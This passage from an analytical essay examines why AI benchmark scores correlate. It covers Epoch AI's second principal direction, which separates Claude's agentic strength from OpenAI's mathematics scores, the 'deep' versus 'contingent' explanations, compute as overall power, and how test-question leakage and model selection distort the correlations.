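The second direction was borderline significant. It separated agentic tasks from two benchmarks of visual understanding and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In agentic tasks, a model carries out a long series of actions, for instance to operate a computer. The five models that scored highest in this direction were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 was the lowest.

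This fits the idea of search emphasis. Epoch notes that Anthropic has concentrated on coding and other agentic work, and that its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar investment in it. But the negative weights don't show that the company gave up mathematical ability to get agentic ability. The second direction has to be uncorrelated with the first, so if the first has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones. FrontierMath's hardest level also has a positive weight on the first direction, so models that are better overall tend to be better at it. Epoch's post doesn't give the correlation between agentic tasks and mathematics in the original scores, so we can't tell from the post whether it is negative.

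The ten models at the two ends aren't independent cases either. Successive versions of Claude come from the same company and probably have similar training, so the contrast may just be a difference between two companies. Epoch also filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models. If a version of Claude lacked a score, the most similar models were probably other versions of Claude, which would make the family look more uniform than it is.

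Epoch considers two explanations for why one direction accounts for so much of the variance. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers the second direction slight evidence for the contingent world and stronger evidence that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data.

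In the contingent world, companies are like van Noordwijk and de Jong's animals, which can both lay more eggs and maintain their bodies better when they have more food. A company with more money can pay for better mathematics and better coding, so the two will correlate across companies even if training in one doesn't improve the other. The models would all have learned by the same algorithm, but that wouldn't cause the correlations.

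### Compute and training choices as power and emphasis

Computing power and the amount of training data are natural counterparts of overall search power, and a developer's choice of what to train on is a natural counterpart of search emphasis. Measurements support part of the first comparison. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models score higher on the general factor, although the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that general capability correlates strongly with the computing power used in training. Release date, which reflects growth in both computing power and know-how, accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in Krakauer's five benchmarks.

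The second comparison is mostly an analogy. None of these studies measured how much of its training each model spent on coding, mathematics or images. Epoch infers Anthropic's emphasis partly from the company's public priorities and partly from the scores, so the scores can't serve as independent evidence that emphasis caused them. In the searcher model, time spent in one region is lost to the others, but training a network on code might also improve its mathematics. If so, the correlation could be positive even among models with equal computing power.

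If the analogy holds, large differences in power between models should hide smaller differences in emphasis. The models in Ilić and Gignac's main comparison of size and ability ranged from about 100 million to 80 billion parameters, a factor of 800. Few developers would neglect a subject enough to outweigh that difference. Models that leading companies released within the same few months probably differ much less in power, so any effect of emphasis should be easiest to see among them.

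The contrast between game players and language models may have a similar cause. The game players all had the same simulator and differed mainly in how they used it, whereas the language models differed widely in size and training. On this account, the average correlation would be 0.106 among game players and 0.73 among language models because the language models differ more in power, not because only they share an algorithm. Luck explains less of the gap. Each game score came from only five attempts, but even if luck made up half of the variance in every score, removing it would raise the average correlation to only about 0.21.

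### Models of similar capability

The clearest evidence of a trade-off would come from models of similar overall power, but there is little data on such models. Krakauer removed the trend over time, but this doesn't leave a group of models with similar power. Companies often release a large and a small model together, and the large one will be above the trend on every benchmark and the small one below it. The remaining share of 77% therefore still includes differences in size, as do his results for separate periods.

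A few pairs of benchmarks seem nearly unrelated. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But few models had scores on both, and HumanEval is one of the benchmarks with scores closest to the maximum. Epoch AI also expects that benchmarks taken only by recent models may produce different rankings of those models. This would not imply a trade-off, since rankings can differ even when the correlation is zero or slightly positive.

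Selecting models with similar overall scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the selection itself creates negative correlations, as it did among the three best solvers in the SAT competition. Researchers would need a measure of power that doesn't depend on the benchmarks, such as the amount of computation used in training. It would be better still to train several models with the same amount of computation but different proportions of code, mathematics and other text. If more code made the models worse at mathematics, the trade-off would be real. If it made them better, the two subjects would support each other, as abilities do in the mutualism model.

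Leaked test questions complicate any such comparison, because a model may have seen a benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, during training. If this happens with only one benchmark, it adds differences in scores that are unrelated to the other benchmarks and lowers the correlations. If questions from many benchmarks are on the same websites, the correlations will rise, because models trained on more of the web will have seen more questions from every benchmark.

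Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that has not leaked and that measures something unusual, then checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. They should in the deep world, but the correlation should be weak in the contingent world, because nobody would have paid to train models in that ability yet. It is hard to tell what counts as unusual, because outsiders can't see what the models were trained on. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known benchmarks a biased sample.
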